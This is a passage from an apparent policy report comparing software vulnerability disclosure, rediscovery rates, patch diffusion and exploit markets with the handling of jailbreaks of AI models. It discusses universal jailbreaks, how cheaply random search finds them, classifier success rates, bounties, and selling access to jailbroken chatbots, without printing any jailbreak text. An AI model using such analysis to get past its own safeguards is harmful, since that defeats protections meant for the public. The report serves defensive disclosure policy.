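Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) reported broadly similar results in an earlier working paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*. They found that vendors respond quickly to instant disclosure, but that disclosure also brings more attacks, which then decline over time. The direction of both effects is fairly well supported, but their sizes are too uncertain to say which is larger.

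### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two groups of researchers published estimates of rediscovery in 2017, and their results differ considerably.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines 14 years of records on 207 software flaws from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Over a one-year interval, outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the flaws the group knew about. In a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), Ablon describes the group as a proxy for a nation state.

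In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used vendors' own records of reported flaws, mainly flaws of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the 2,679 flaws were rediscovered.

| Source and data | Flaws | Period in which a second finder counts | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploit group | 207 | 90 days | 0.87% |
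| The same | 207 | 1 year | 5.76% |
| The same | 207 | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | First report to public patch | 10.8% |
| The same, Firefox | 472 | First report to public patch | 14.0% |
| The same, Android | 352 | First report to public patch | 21.9% |
| The same, OpenSSL | 57 | First report to public patch | 3.5% |

Much of the gap probably comes from who was looking for the flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from people who report them publicly, and use different techniques. Two people looking for bugs in the same browser have more in common, and may even run the same fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software to make it crash. If both find the same bug that way, Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery, because attackers can run the fuzzer too.

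The age of the flaws also matters. RAND's one-year figure describes a stockpile, which can include flaws that have already stayed secret for years. New flaws may be more likely to be rediscovered. The group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. Not all of these were rediscovered, since an exploit's life can also end when its finder publishes the flaw. Every flaw in Herr's data had just been reported, which is closer to what a coordinator faces when setting an embargo.

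In Herr's data, a second party had reported 6.9% of Chrome flaws and 13.9% of Android flaws within a month of the first report. These reports made up more than 60% of all rediscoveries recorded within a year. The real share might be smaller, because people who find a flaw after its patch is public have little reason to report it.

The estimates also depend on how researchers interpret the records. In Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier first reported that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. CyberSecPolitics' *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017) objected that they had counted merged bug records as rediscoveries, although a merge does not show that two people found the bug. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged that Google's testing software had generated many of the duplicates and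 that others were repeat reports from one person. The estimated rediscovery rate for Chrome fell from about 14% in the original paper to 6.2% in the joint talk, then rose to 10.8% after the researchers checked the duplicates by hand.

Other errors make the rates too low. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. More importantly, criminals and intelligence agencies rarely report what they find. The risk of an embargo depends on the chance that someone malicious finds the flaw and keeps quiet, which neither group of researchers could observe.

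Rediscovery may also depend on a flaw's severity. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. If severe flaws are harder to find, embargoes may work best for the flaws where they matter most. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) later used rediscovery in the Chromium and Firefox programmes to measure directly how hard flaws are to find, and found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others.

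If attackers found flaws at the rates in Herr's data, most embargoes of about a month would end before an attacker found the flaw. Even for Android, about 86% of flaws had no second report within that time.

### The 2026 dispute over flaws found by AI

These rates date from before people could use language models to search code for flaws. If many people use the same model to search the same code, they are likely to find some of the same flaws. Jeremy Stanley, who handles flaw reports for several large open-source projects, raised this problem on a security mailing list in April 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop keeping such reports secret.

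Stanley's projects have a maximum embargo of 90 days. In a follow-up message, Stanley explained that the high volume of reports was causing accidental leaks before a fix was ready or before distributors and deployers had enough warning. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws still under embargo, which might expose the details to other users. Making reports public on arrival would let more of the community help. These arguments concern workload and leaks, so they would still have some force even if rediscovery were rare.

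Colleagues who favoured keeping embargoes told Stanley that some business licences include a promise to keep one customer's information from reaching another. They also said that new data takes about six months to enter a public model, which is longer than the embargo. These points are a reasonable answer to the worry about leaks through training data, although Stanley doubts that the delay is the same for every service or will stay that long. They do not address the possibility that the current model can already find the flaw unaided.

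They also argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so calling a flaw trivial to find with one amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. But the price matters, because more attackers can afford a cheaper search.

Another participant, Lucas Holt, argued that people who publish a flaw immediately should at least use their AI to include a possible patch. Stanley agreed and decided, for the time being, to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services during any embargo. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley's original suggestion.

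Maintainers could test Stanley's assumption by using their own records to count how many flaws arrive from more than one reporter, as Herr and colleagues did, and comparing the rate for AI-found flaws with the rate for flaws people find by hand. Stanley doesn't give these rates. If 60% or 70% of AI-found flaws were reported again by someone else within the first week, a 90-day embargo would be hard to defend. If the rate were close to Chrome's, embargoes would still protect users from most attackers, and the projects would mainly need more staff or faster fixes.

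Publishing early also does more harm if attackers can exploit a flaw quickly. The group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, and the honeypots' average times to a first attack were 16 and 40 days. These figures are all from 2016 or earlier. AI that writes exploits would probably shorten these times, so publishing without a patch could become more dangerous just as embargoes become less useful.

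### Which findings apply to jailbreaks

The finding that publication leads to earlier attacks probably applies to jailbreaks too, and the effect may be stronger. Attackers usually have to write working code to exploit a published software flaw, but they can often paste a published jailbreak straight into a chat window, so the first attack could come within hours instead of weeks.

Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure leads to faster countermeasures, but this benefit may be smaller for jailbreaks. A company's security staff can often block a known software attack on their own network before the vendor has a patch. A deployer can add a filter or switch models, but otherwise has to wait for the provider.

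Publicity probably makes AI providers fix jailbreaks faster too, since they have reputations to protect. The 29-day estimate doesn't show how much faster, because a provider that can retrain a classifier in a week cannot save 29 days. Publicity could save more time on a fine-tuned derivative, which its deployer has to retrain, but only if someone names the deployer. Most public criticism of a jailbreak is likely to fall on the company that made the base model.

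Attackers can study a patch to a program or an open-weight model on their own computers, but they can see only which requests a hosted classifier blocks. The shorter delay before attacks on patched software is therefore a reason to be cautious about releasing new open weights, but much less of a reason to be cautious about updating a hosted classifier.

The rediscovery rates apply least well to jailbreaks. Herr and colleagues could usually match two reports to the same faulty code, but a jailbreak has no equivalent to match. If two people use the same trick with different wording, a researcher could count one discovery or two, and the rate would depend heavily on that choice. The closest software case in their data is Stagefright, a group of Android flaws that let attackers take over a phone with a media message. The patch for the original flaw left many related ones open, and people found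 several of those independently.

Providers of hosted models could directly estimate how often attackers find a jailbreak before an honest researcher reports it, which the software researchers could not do for vulnerabilities. When a report arrives, a provider can search its stored traffic for earlier uses of the technique. The search would miss some reworded versions and any use older than the logs. If providers pooled their results, a coordinator could base the length of an embargo on evidence about jailbreaks instead of a rate taken from web browsers.

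## How slowly software patches reach the systems that need them

After a vendor writes a patch, other companies often have to adapt or approve it, and then someone usually has to install it. Researchers have measured how patches spread (patch diffusion) across web servers, desktop programs and phones. They typically find a burst of updates in the first weeks, then a long period in which few of the remaining systems are patched.

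### Servers that an administrator has to update

On July 30, 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web connections, announced a flaw that let attackers take over a server. They released patches the same day, and the major open-source operating systems had updates ready within two days. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) tested 891 web servers twice a day to see which were still vulnerable. Administrators fixed 16% in the first day and about a fifth within a week. After 27 days, 60% were still vulnerable.

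Rescorla fitted a curve to the results, where *t* is the number of days since the announcement:

Percentage still vulnerable = 36*e*^(−0.11*t*) + 60

The 60 represents servers whose administrators did not respond to the announcement. The other part halves about every six days and falls to 1.3 percentage points by day 30. On this curve, withholding the technical details from day 30 to day 90 would have given almost nobody else time to patch. Rescorla therefore argues that vendors should publish full details within a month of the patch or not at all.

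In September a worm called Slapper started breaking into unpatched servers automatically, which prompted some of the remaining administrators to update. This second wave of updates levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable.

Waiting to install a patch can be reasonable. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes the trade-off between installing a new patch, which may have bugs that make a system unstable, and waiting, which leaves the system open to attack. Updating was also easier for some administrators than for others. By day 28, administrators had fixed about 70% of the servers that started on the newest version of OpenSSL, but none of those on the oldest versions.

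Hosting companies were generally faster, because one company could update many servers at once. Among operators with one to four servers in the sample, 71% of servers were still vulnerable at day 27, compared with 15% at Verio, a hosting company with 69 servers in the sample. But Alabanza, another hosting company, fixed nothing until the worm appeared.

Rescorla found that administrators could have removed the danger by changing one setting and restarting the server, but at most ten did so. Rescorla thinks most did not know about this option, since over 90% of the vendors' notices left out the detail that pointed to it. A deployer's own filter is a similar stopgap against jailbreaks, and deployers may not use it unless the provider tells them exactly what to do.

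The first patched OpenSSL release let attackers crash servers, so the developers issued a corrected version ten days after the original announcement. By day 27, fewer than 5% of the servers ran it, and administrators who had installed the first release generally did not update again. Jailbreak fixes often miss variants, so deployers may face several rounds of updates. If each round requires them to retrain a model, many may stop after the first.

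Administrators responded much faster to Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, including its encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the flaw became public on April 7, 2014. Two days later the share was 11.5%, and by June 4 it was 3.1%, so roughly 6% to 13% of the initially vulnerable sites were still exposed after two months. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the scanner sometimes timed out and recorded a vulnerable server as safe.

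Almost all of the decline came in the first two weeks. The 100 most popular sites all patched within 48 hours. Across the whole internet, ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers, though they had only 8.6% of all encrypted web servers. In late April, the vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day, mainly because a few hosting companies updated their machines.

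After patching, a site's operator also needed a new private key and certificate, because attackers might already have copied the old key. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% kept the old key, so the replacement gave them no protection.

### What happens when someone notifies the operators

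Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They left out embedded devices, such as printers and firewalls, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them. They split the remaining contacts at random, emailing one half on April 28 and the other on May 7. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide.

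| Time since the first emails | Contacts already emailed | Contacts not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% had begun patching | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The difference at eight days is 12.7 percentage points, a 47% increase. This is stronger evidence than most in the field because the groups were assigned at random. However, Durumeric and colleagues counted a contact as patching if it had fixed at least one of its machines, so the figures overstate how many operators had finished patching. About 57% of each group eventually patched, but the experiment cannot show how many in the second group would have done so without an email.

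All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action, so lack of awareness does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Operators most often said that they did not directly control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. If those answers are typical, the list of machines was probably the most useful part of the email. In that case, a provider notifying deployers about a jailbreak would do better to name the affected product than to send everyone a general warning.

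Durumeric and colleagues believe that poor coordination in disclosing the Heartbleed vulnerability delayed patching. The OpenSSL developers told several Linux distributors about it less than a day before making it public, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had no advance warning. The first attack the researchers observed came about 21 hours after the public disclosure.

### Code that several programs share

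When several programs include the same faulty code, each vendor has to release its own patch. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, using five years of records from 8.4 million computers. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared. The two patches for each shared flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart. Only seven pairs came out on the same day.

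When two programs share a flaw but receive patches at different times, attackers have time to study the first patch and attack the other program. This can happen even when one company controls both programs. In one case, Adobe began patching Flash Player six days before it began patching the same flaw in Adobe Reader, which could play Flash content inside documents.

Users could also patch one copy and overlook another. Half the computers had Flash both as a browser plugin and inside Adobe Air, a system for running web applications on the desktop. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach an outdated copy even when the one in regular use was up to date. Installing a new program could bring back an old version of the faulty code.

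Automatic updating helped, but less than one might expect. The table shows the median number of days a patch took to reach half of the vulnerable computers, for program versions that updated silently and for those that needed the user to act. It leaves out patches that never reached half during the study.

| Program | Silent updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 20 | 26 |
| Adobe Reader | 62 | 97 |
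| Flash Player | 107 | 158 |
| Average of all ten programs | 27 | 41 |

Most of these programs introduced silent updates partway through the study or later, so other changes over time could explain some of the difference. Earlier research that Nappa and colleagues summarise found much faster uptake. After a Windows patch came out, 80% of Windows Update users received it within 24 hours. Chrome updates itself without asking the user, and 97% of active Chrome browsers had a new version within 21 days.

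Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome took 447 days to patch 95% of vulnerable computers. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 21 days because the earlier researchers counted only browsers in use, while Nappa and colleagues also counted installed copies that people seldom opened. The 21-day figure is better for estimating how many active users are at risk, but the 447-day figure matters if an attacker can get an old copy to run.

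Slow patching gives attackers a large advantage. When an exploit for one of these flaws appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers already patched was at most 14%.

### Phones and the upstream patch gap

An Android update can pass through five groups. Google publishes the fix, chip makers update their drivers if necessary, handset makers adapt and test the software, mobile carriers test it again, and users install it. A handset maker may have to prepare up to 1,500 variations of one update.

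*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues) compared Google's monthly security bulletins with announcements from the four largest US carriers between August 2015 and December 2019. Handset makers and carriers together added a median delay of 24 days. Data from a social network with 9.1 million user accounts suggest that users took a median of 11 more days to install the updates. The users' real delay may be shorter, because the researchers could only see an update when someone next opened the app, about every six days.

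The 24 days are hard to divide between handset makers and carriers, but delays for the same brand can differ widely between networks. Updates took a median of 10 days to reach Motorola phones on T-Mobile and 37 days on AT&T. Carriers do not always slow updates, however. Samsung phones tied to a carrier received them about four days earlier than unlocked ones, perhaps because Jones and colleagues looked at popular models that companies prioritise.

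The medians also exclude updates that phones never received. The average phone model received only about 35% of the monthly updates, and support fell sharply once a model was three years old. A phone that misses an update gets those fixes in the next one it receives, so the wait for a particular fix can be much longer than 24 days. These figures are for the United States. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, which covers 567,000 update records from 98 countries between 2014 and 2024, reports notable differences in timing between handset makers, device types and regions.

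Google has tried to reduce patch delays with Project Treble, which separates Android from the chip maker's code. Treble cut the average delay by 7 days, but phones with it still waited 19 days. More effectively, Google can update some Android libraries directly through its app store, without waiting for handset makers or carriers.

Jones and colleagues measure from when Google publishes its bulletin, so they miss earlier delays at the chip makers and other suppliers whose code goes into a phone. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious software flaws, calls this earlier delay the "upstream patch gap", meaning the time between a supplier having a fix and the companies that use its code adding it to their own products.

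A flaw in Dolby's audio decoder shows how long a patch can take to reach the devices that need it. Attackers could exploit the flaw by sending an audio message, which the phone would process before the user opened it. The dates come from Google Project Zero (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| September 18 | First fixes reach ChromeOS, Google's laptop system | 84 |
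| October 8 | Google's Pixel team receives the patch from Dolby | 104 |
| October 15 | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| November 12 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship a fix | 139 |
| January 5, 2026 | Google ships a fix for Pixel phones | 193 |

Pixel users waited 109 days for the patch after the first fix existed. Google's phone team received the patch after 20 days and shipped it 89 days later. The flaw was public for 82 of the 109 days.

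Google Project Zero blames part of the delay on Dolby's public notice, which wrongly suggested that attackers would need other flaws to exploit this one. Android rated the flaw as moderate, while Samsung rated it as critical and patched it sooner. Ratings may also have affected how quickly Google fixed two Pixel flaws. Google took 199 days to fix a Pixel 9 driver flaw that it first rated as moderate. It fixed a Pixel 10 flaw with the same impact, which it rated as high from the start, in 71 days (Google Project Zero, 2026). Two cases are not enough to show that the ratings affected patching speed, but a provider that plays down a jailbreak could plausibly slow its deployers in the same way.

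In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial policy to reduce the upstream gap. Vendors still have 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they meet that deadline, users get 30 more days to adopt the patch. Under the new policy, Project Zero also announces the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline about a week after each report. Willis hopes that companies using the product will see the notice and ask the supplier about a fix. The notice leaves out technical details that could help attackers find the flaw.

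The results so far do not show whether the policy works. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list last updated on November 3, 2026, gives the date when a user's device first had protection for only 11 of the 57 fixed reports from 2026. All 11 dates match the day of the fix, and the vendors are companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that ship updates directly to users. None of the reports about the Linux kernel or graphics chips, where the upstream gap matters most, gives a date, though an entry of "Unknown" may mean only that nobody checked.

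Six further reports were past their deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android or Pixel products. The only clear measurement of a downstream delay in the 2025 list is for a Samsung fix, which took 21 days to reach a Galaxy S24 Ultra. The date when the first device is protected is a weak measure, because other devices can get the fix much later. The list dates the Dolby fix to September 18, when ChromeOS received it, more than three months before Pixel phones did. That flaw was also part of the trial, so early public notice did not prevent the delay.

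### Packages that depend on other packages

Open-source packages often build on other packages, so a fix may have to pass through several maintainers before it reaches a running program. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, was hard to remove partly for this reason. Many programs included Log4j only because some other package needed it, and their developers did not always know it was there.

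Naked Security (2017) describes an earlier case, in which researchers publicised a serious flaw in open-source code in 2015. Many of the affected projects did not update themselves, although people had assumed they would. In March 2016 a Google employee started writing the updates for them and recruited colleagues to help. They soon found they also had to patch the projects that depended on those projects, and so on down the chain. By the end of 2016, the flaw had played a part in ransom attacks on a Baltimore hospital and San Francisco's transport agency.

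Each update may take little work, but any maintainer who doesn't make it can block the fix for everyone further down. If a fix has to pass through four packages, and each maintainer independently has an 80% chance of updating (an invented figure), the program at the end has a 41% chance of receiving it. Most programs can therefore stay exposed even when most maintainers update.

Nappa and colleagues consider letting the maintainers of a shared library send patches straight to users' computers. Users would not have to wait for anyone else to pass a patch on, but the patch could break programs that nobody had tested with the new version. Developers who pin their software to one exact version of a package avoid that risk, but they don't get patches automatically.

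### Which model deployments these cases resemble

A wrapped deployment is better placed than any of these systems to receive a classifier fix. The process is most like Chrome's silent updating, except that the provider doesn't have to wait for anyone to restart a program. The drawback is the risk Beattie and colleagues describe, that the fix itself may be faulty. An administrator can test a patch before installing it, but a deployer may learn about a faulty classifier from its own customers. When the fix comes in new weights, the deployer's position is closer to a server administrator's.

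Models resold through cloud companies are like phones in that another company stands between the provider and the customer. The delay should usually be shorter for models, because a cloud company can change one hosted system for all its customers, while a handset maker adapts each update to many devices. The phone data also support keeping safeguards separate from the model where possible. A provider can update a separate classifier without a new model release, much as Google can update some Android libraries without a new phone release.

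A jailbreak that works on several providers' models, or on a base model and its fine-tuned derivatives, most closely resembles a software vulnerability in shared code. Each company releases its own fix, so the slowest company's users remain exposed after the others have finished. One important difference is that a fine-tuned derivative has no separate faulty part to replace, as a software vendor would replace a faulty library with a corrected copy.

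Open-weight models that deployers run themselves are most like the servers, and derivatives built on other derivatives are like chains of packages. The software figures probably overstate how quickly these deployers would fix a jailbreak. Server operators had a strong reason to patch Heartbleed because it endangered their own keys and customers. Deployers have less reason to act on a jailbreak that mainly harms outsiders. Rescorla's finding that 60% of servers were still vulnerable after a month seems a more realistic starting point than the Heartbleed figures, though neither comes from AI models.

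Notifying deployers would be harder too. Durumeric and colleagues could scan the internet, identify vulnerable servers without exploiting them, and look up a contact for each address. Many copies of an open-weight model have no public address. Even when a tester can reach a copy, they may have to try a jailbreak many times to tell whether a fix is in place. A coordinator could start with the companies that host models for many customers, since a few hosting companies accounted for much of the progress in fixing both OpenSSL flaws.

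## Evidence from exploit markets and bug bounties

Someone who finds a software flaw can often sell it instead of reporting it for free. The vendor may pay a bounty, a security company may buy the flaw to protect its own subscribers, and a broker or criminal may buy it for use in attacks. A coordinator who offers no money competes with all these buyers. Jailbreaks attract some of the same buyers, but they are harder to sell because they are easy to copy and can suddenly stop working.

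### Why a private buyer can leave users worse off

In the early 2000s the security firm iDefense began paying people for software flaws and warning its subscribers about them. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models whether this improves on CERT/CC, which pays nothing and warns everyone. In the model, an honest finder and an attacker race to find a single flaw. The firm pays the finder a reward and charges users a subscription.

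The reward makes the finder work harder, so the attacker is less likely to find the flaw first and puts in less effort. But the company protects only paying customers, and the model's equations imply that only a third of users subscribe at the most profitable price. The other two-thirds each have less to lose, but together they account for about 30% of the potential losses.

The company can also profit by leaking the flaw once its subscribers are safe, because exposing everyone else to attack makes a subscription worth more. Kannan and Telang find that a company free to leak is almost always worse for users than an unpaid coordinator, even when nobody volunteers reports to that coordinator. This is a prediction about incentives and doesn't show that iDefense leaked anything.

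The table applies their equations to the values they use in their graphs. The units are arbitrary, and the costs include subscriptions and publicly funded rewards.

| Who handles the flaw | Cost if neither side finds it without effort | Cost if each side has a 20% chance of finding it without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid coordinator | 13.9 | 17.3 |
| Private company that does not leak | 12.9 | 18.1 |
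| Private company that leaks | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Publicly funded coordinator that pays finders | 10.8 | 14.3 |

With these values, a company that doesn't leak is better than an unpaid coordinator only if the chance of finding the flaw without effort is below about 12%. Above that, enough reports arrive for free that the subscription fees cost users more than the extra reports are worth. A publicly funded coordinator does best because it pays for reports and still warns everyone.

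The model fits jailbreaks poorly in one respect because it assumes a single flaw. If an AI model has dozens of universal jailbreaks, an attacker who loses the race for one can look for another, so rewards would discourage attackers much less. Rewards would still help if the provider used each report to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

### What paid reporting did to attacks

Ransbotham's 2008 thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, uses intrusion alerts from 2006 and 2007 to compare attacks on flaws first disclosed through two paid programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, with attacks on flaws disclosed through unpaid channels such as CERT/CC.

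Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws in the main sample. Paid reporting made no clear difference to whether they ever exploited a flaw. In the first week after disclosure, the odds of exploitation were about 74% lower for flaws from the paid programmes, but attackers exploited only 39 flaws that early, and the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence is stronger for the volume of alerts, which was about 28% lower for flaws from the paid programmes.

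The later versions do not fully agree. A 2008 conference paper by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, also found no drop in the likelihood of exploitation, but it found slower exploitation and fewer alerts. Their 2012 journal article of the same name reports those two effects and a lower risk of exploitation. All three versions find fewer attempts, so that result deserves the most weight.

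It is less clear that the money caused the reduction. The paid programmes handled only 2.6% of the flaws published in those two years, and those flaws differed from the rest. For example, a smaller share of them could be exploited over a network. Ransbotham adjusts for this and other recorded differences, but cannot rule out unrecorded ones. The thesis also suggests that the benefit may come from restricting who sees the details, and that some rewards may go to people who would have reported the flaw anyway. In that case, an unpaid coordinator that kept the details equally private might do as well.

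The odds of exploitation were about three times as high for flaws that already had a detection signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognise an attack. Ransbotham takes this as some evidence that attackers learn from signatures, which would be relevant to companies that sell jailbreak detection. But security companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which would produce the same result.

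### What sets the price of an exploit

Some brokers publish price lists for flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. These lists are advertisements that give the most a broker says it would pay for a flaw that meets all its conditions, not what any seller received. The same caution applies to the top rewards in bounty programmes. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a maximum for exceptional critical security flaws, and a typical payment could be far lower.

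The price of an exploit depends mainly on how much it earns, how long it lasts and how reliably it works. Suppose an exploit earns an attacker $1,000 on each day that it works, and the attacker expects it to last 100 days. A buyer would pay at most $100,000 for it. If it works on only half of those days, the maximum falls to $50,000.

Exclusive access to an exploit is worth more to a buyer because the vendor is more likely to notice the exploit when more people use it. If selling to ten buyers cuts the exploit's expected life to 20 days, each would pay at most $10,000. The seller could still collect $100,000, twice the exclusive price, if no buyer resells it. A seller with only one possible buyer may have to accept much less than the exploit is worth to that buyer.

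The cost of a substitute also limits what buyers will pay for an exploit, since nobody needs to spend $50,000 if they can find an equally good exploit for $300.

Vendors have options besides outbidding attackers. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, describes a model of the market for unknown flaws in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. In this model, price alone does not determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The paper concludes that rewarding better tools for finding flaws is a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stockpiles. Automated searches for jailbreaks might have a similar effect, particularly if the provider can retrain a classifier on the results.

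### Why jailbreaks are hard to sell

The software exploits in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average, but a jailbreak for a hosted model has an uncertain lifetime because the provider can block it for every user at once. Anthropic found that its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average instead of just over one. A criminal's stock of jailbreaks could lose most of its value when a provider turns on a classifier like this.

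Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. Buyers want to know that a jailbreak works before they pay, but a seller who hands over the text for testing has already given it away. After the sale, any buyer can resell or post it. Software exploits have the same problem, but they often take more skill to use, and a seller can offer technical support that a pirated copy lacks.

Free jailbreaks lower the price further. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X for attention. Prices also depend on how well the provider protects its model. For the two weaker models that Timm and colleagues tested, a random search finds a universal jailbreak for under $300, so a buyer who could run that search would have little reason to pay thousands of dollars. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a jailbreak for either could sell for a high price, at least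 until the provider noticed it.

A seller can keep buyers from copying a jailbreak by selling access to a chatbot that uses it. Customers would see the answers but not the text that produced them, and the seller could replace a blocked jailbreak without telling anyone. However, an advertisement for an "unrestricted" chatbot is weak evidence of a trade in jailbreaks, because the seller could be running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed or selling something that doesn't work.

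Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. These reports show that criminals want what jailbroken models can do, but not that they buy jailbreaks. A group that can teach its members to find jailbreaks may not need to buy any, so the Boko Haram case is, if anything, a reason to doubt that a large market exists.

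Researchers had similar trouble measuring the trade in software exploits. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) noted that many researchers had studied how attackers make money, but none had produced a quantitative account of how attackers acquire and deploy their attacks. Estimating the price of a jailbreak would require records of completed sales, not just counts of advertisements or forum posts, and ideally a test of whether the product worked.

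### What legitimate buyers pay

Bounties provide much better price data, although most of the figures are maximum rewards.

| Date | Buyer | Offer or payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic | Up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | $55,000 in total, paid to four teams |
| July and August 2025 | OpenAI | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts |
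| April 2026 | OpenAI | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 |
| October 2026 | 0DIN | $500 to $15,000 for a flaw in a generative AI system |

OpenAI's bounties in the table cover biological risks, and the 2025 ones also cover chemistry. Under the August 2025 terms, the top prize required a single prompt that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the bounty a continuous private programme, but participants still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns such as the bio bounty.

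The top reward for a jailbreak is less than a third of OpenAI's $172,000 maximum for an ordinary security flaw. The gap fits the prediction that vendors undervalue harm to people who aren't their customers, but doesn't prove it, because security flaws may take more skill to find and the two maximums apply to findings of different severity.

The rewards look small compared with the work. In Anthropic's two-month test of a prototype classifier, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000. A single full prize would have come to at most $5 per hour of their combined work. In a one-week public challenge in February 2025, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a demonstration model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The $55,000 in prizes averages about $162 per participant, though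 four teams won all of it. Many people will evidently try to jailbreak models for little money, perhaps because they enjoy it, want recognition or care about safety.

Anthropic also avoids competing with criminals for some jailbreaks by buying them early. Its 2024 programme and a later one both tested unreleased safeguards. Attackers have little use for a jailbreak against a system that nobody can access, and Anthropic can fix the flaw before any deployer depends on the safeguard.

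### Buying jailbreak reports and reselling access

Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) is closer to the private company in Kannan and Telang's model, because it buys reports about many companies' AI models and sells access to those reports. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its weights. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that get information about illegal drugs from Claude models, possibly because they are too common to be worth buying.

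Under 0DIN's terms, finders can first send a general description without the full method. Within three business days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw qualifies and roughly how much it would pay, so they can decide whether to send the rest. This partly solves the problem that a buyer can easily copy a method once they have seen it. The finder still has to trust 0DIN, because it alone decides the final reward.

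0DIN also pays for some duplicates. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they share the reward. For a low-severity flaw, the second finder gets 50% of the reward and the third gets 20%. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2026 terms gave the top prize only for the first success. A finder who suspects someone else has already claimed such a prize has less reason to report, even though a second report would show the provider that other people can find the same jailbreak. 0DIN could help fill the gap in data on jailbreak rediscovery by publishing its records of duplicates with a clear rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same.

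After agreeing to buy a report, 0DIN tries to send the affected vendor an overview, and the vendor can ask for the full details. For a flaw in a model, there is no fixed deadline, and 0DIN publishes once it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. For a flaw in an application, a vendor that responds has up to 120 days.

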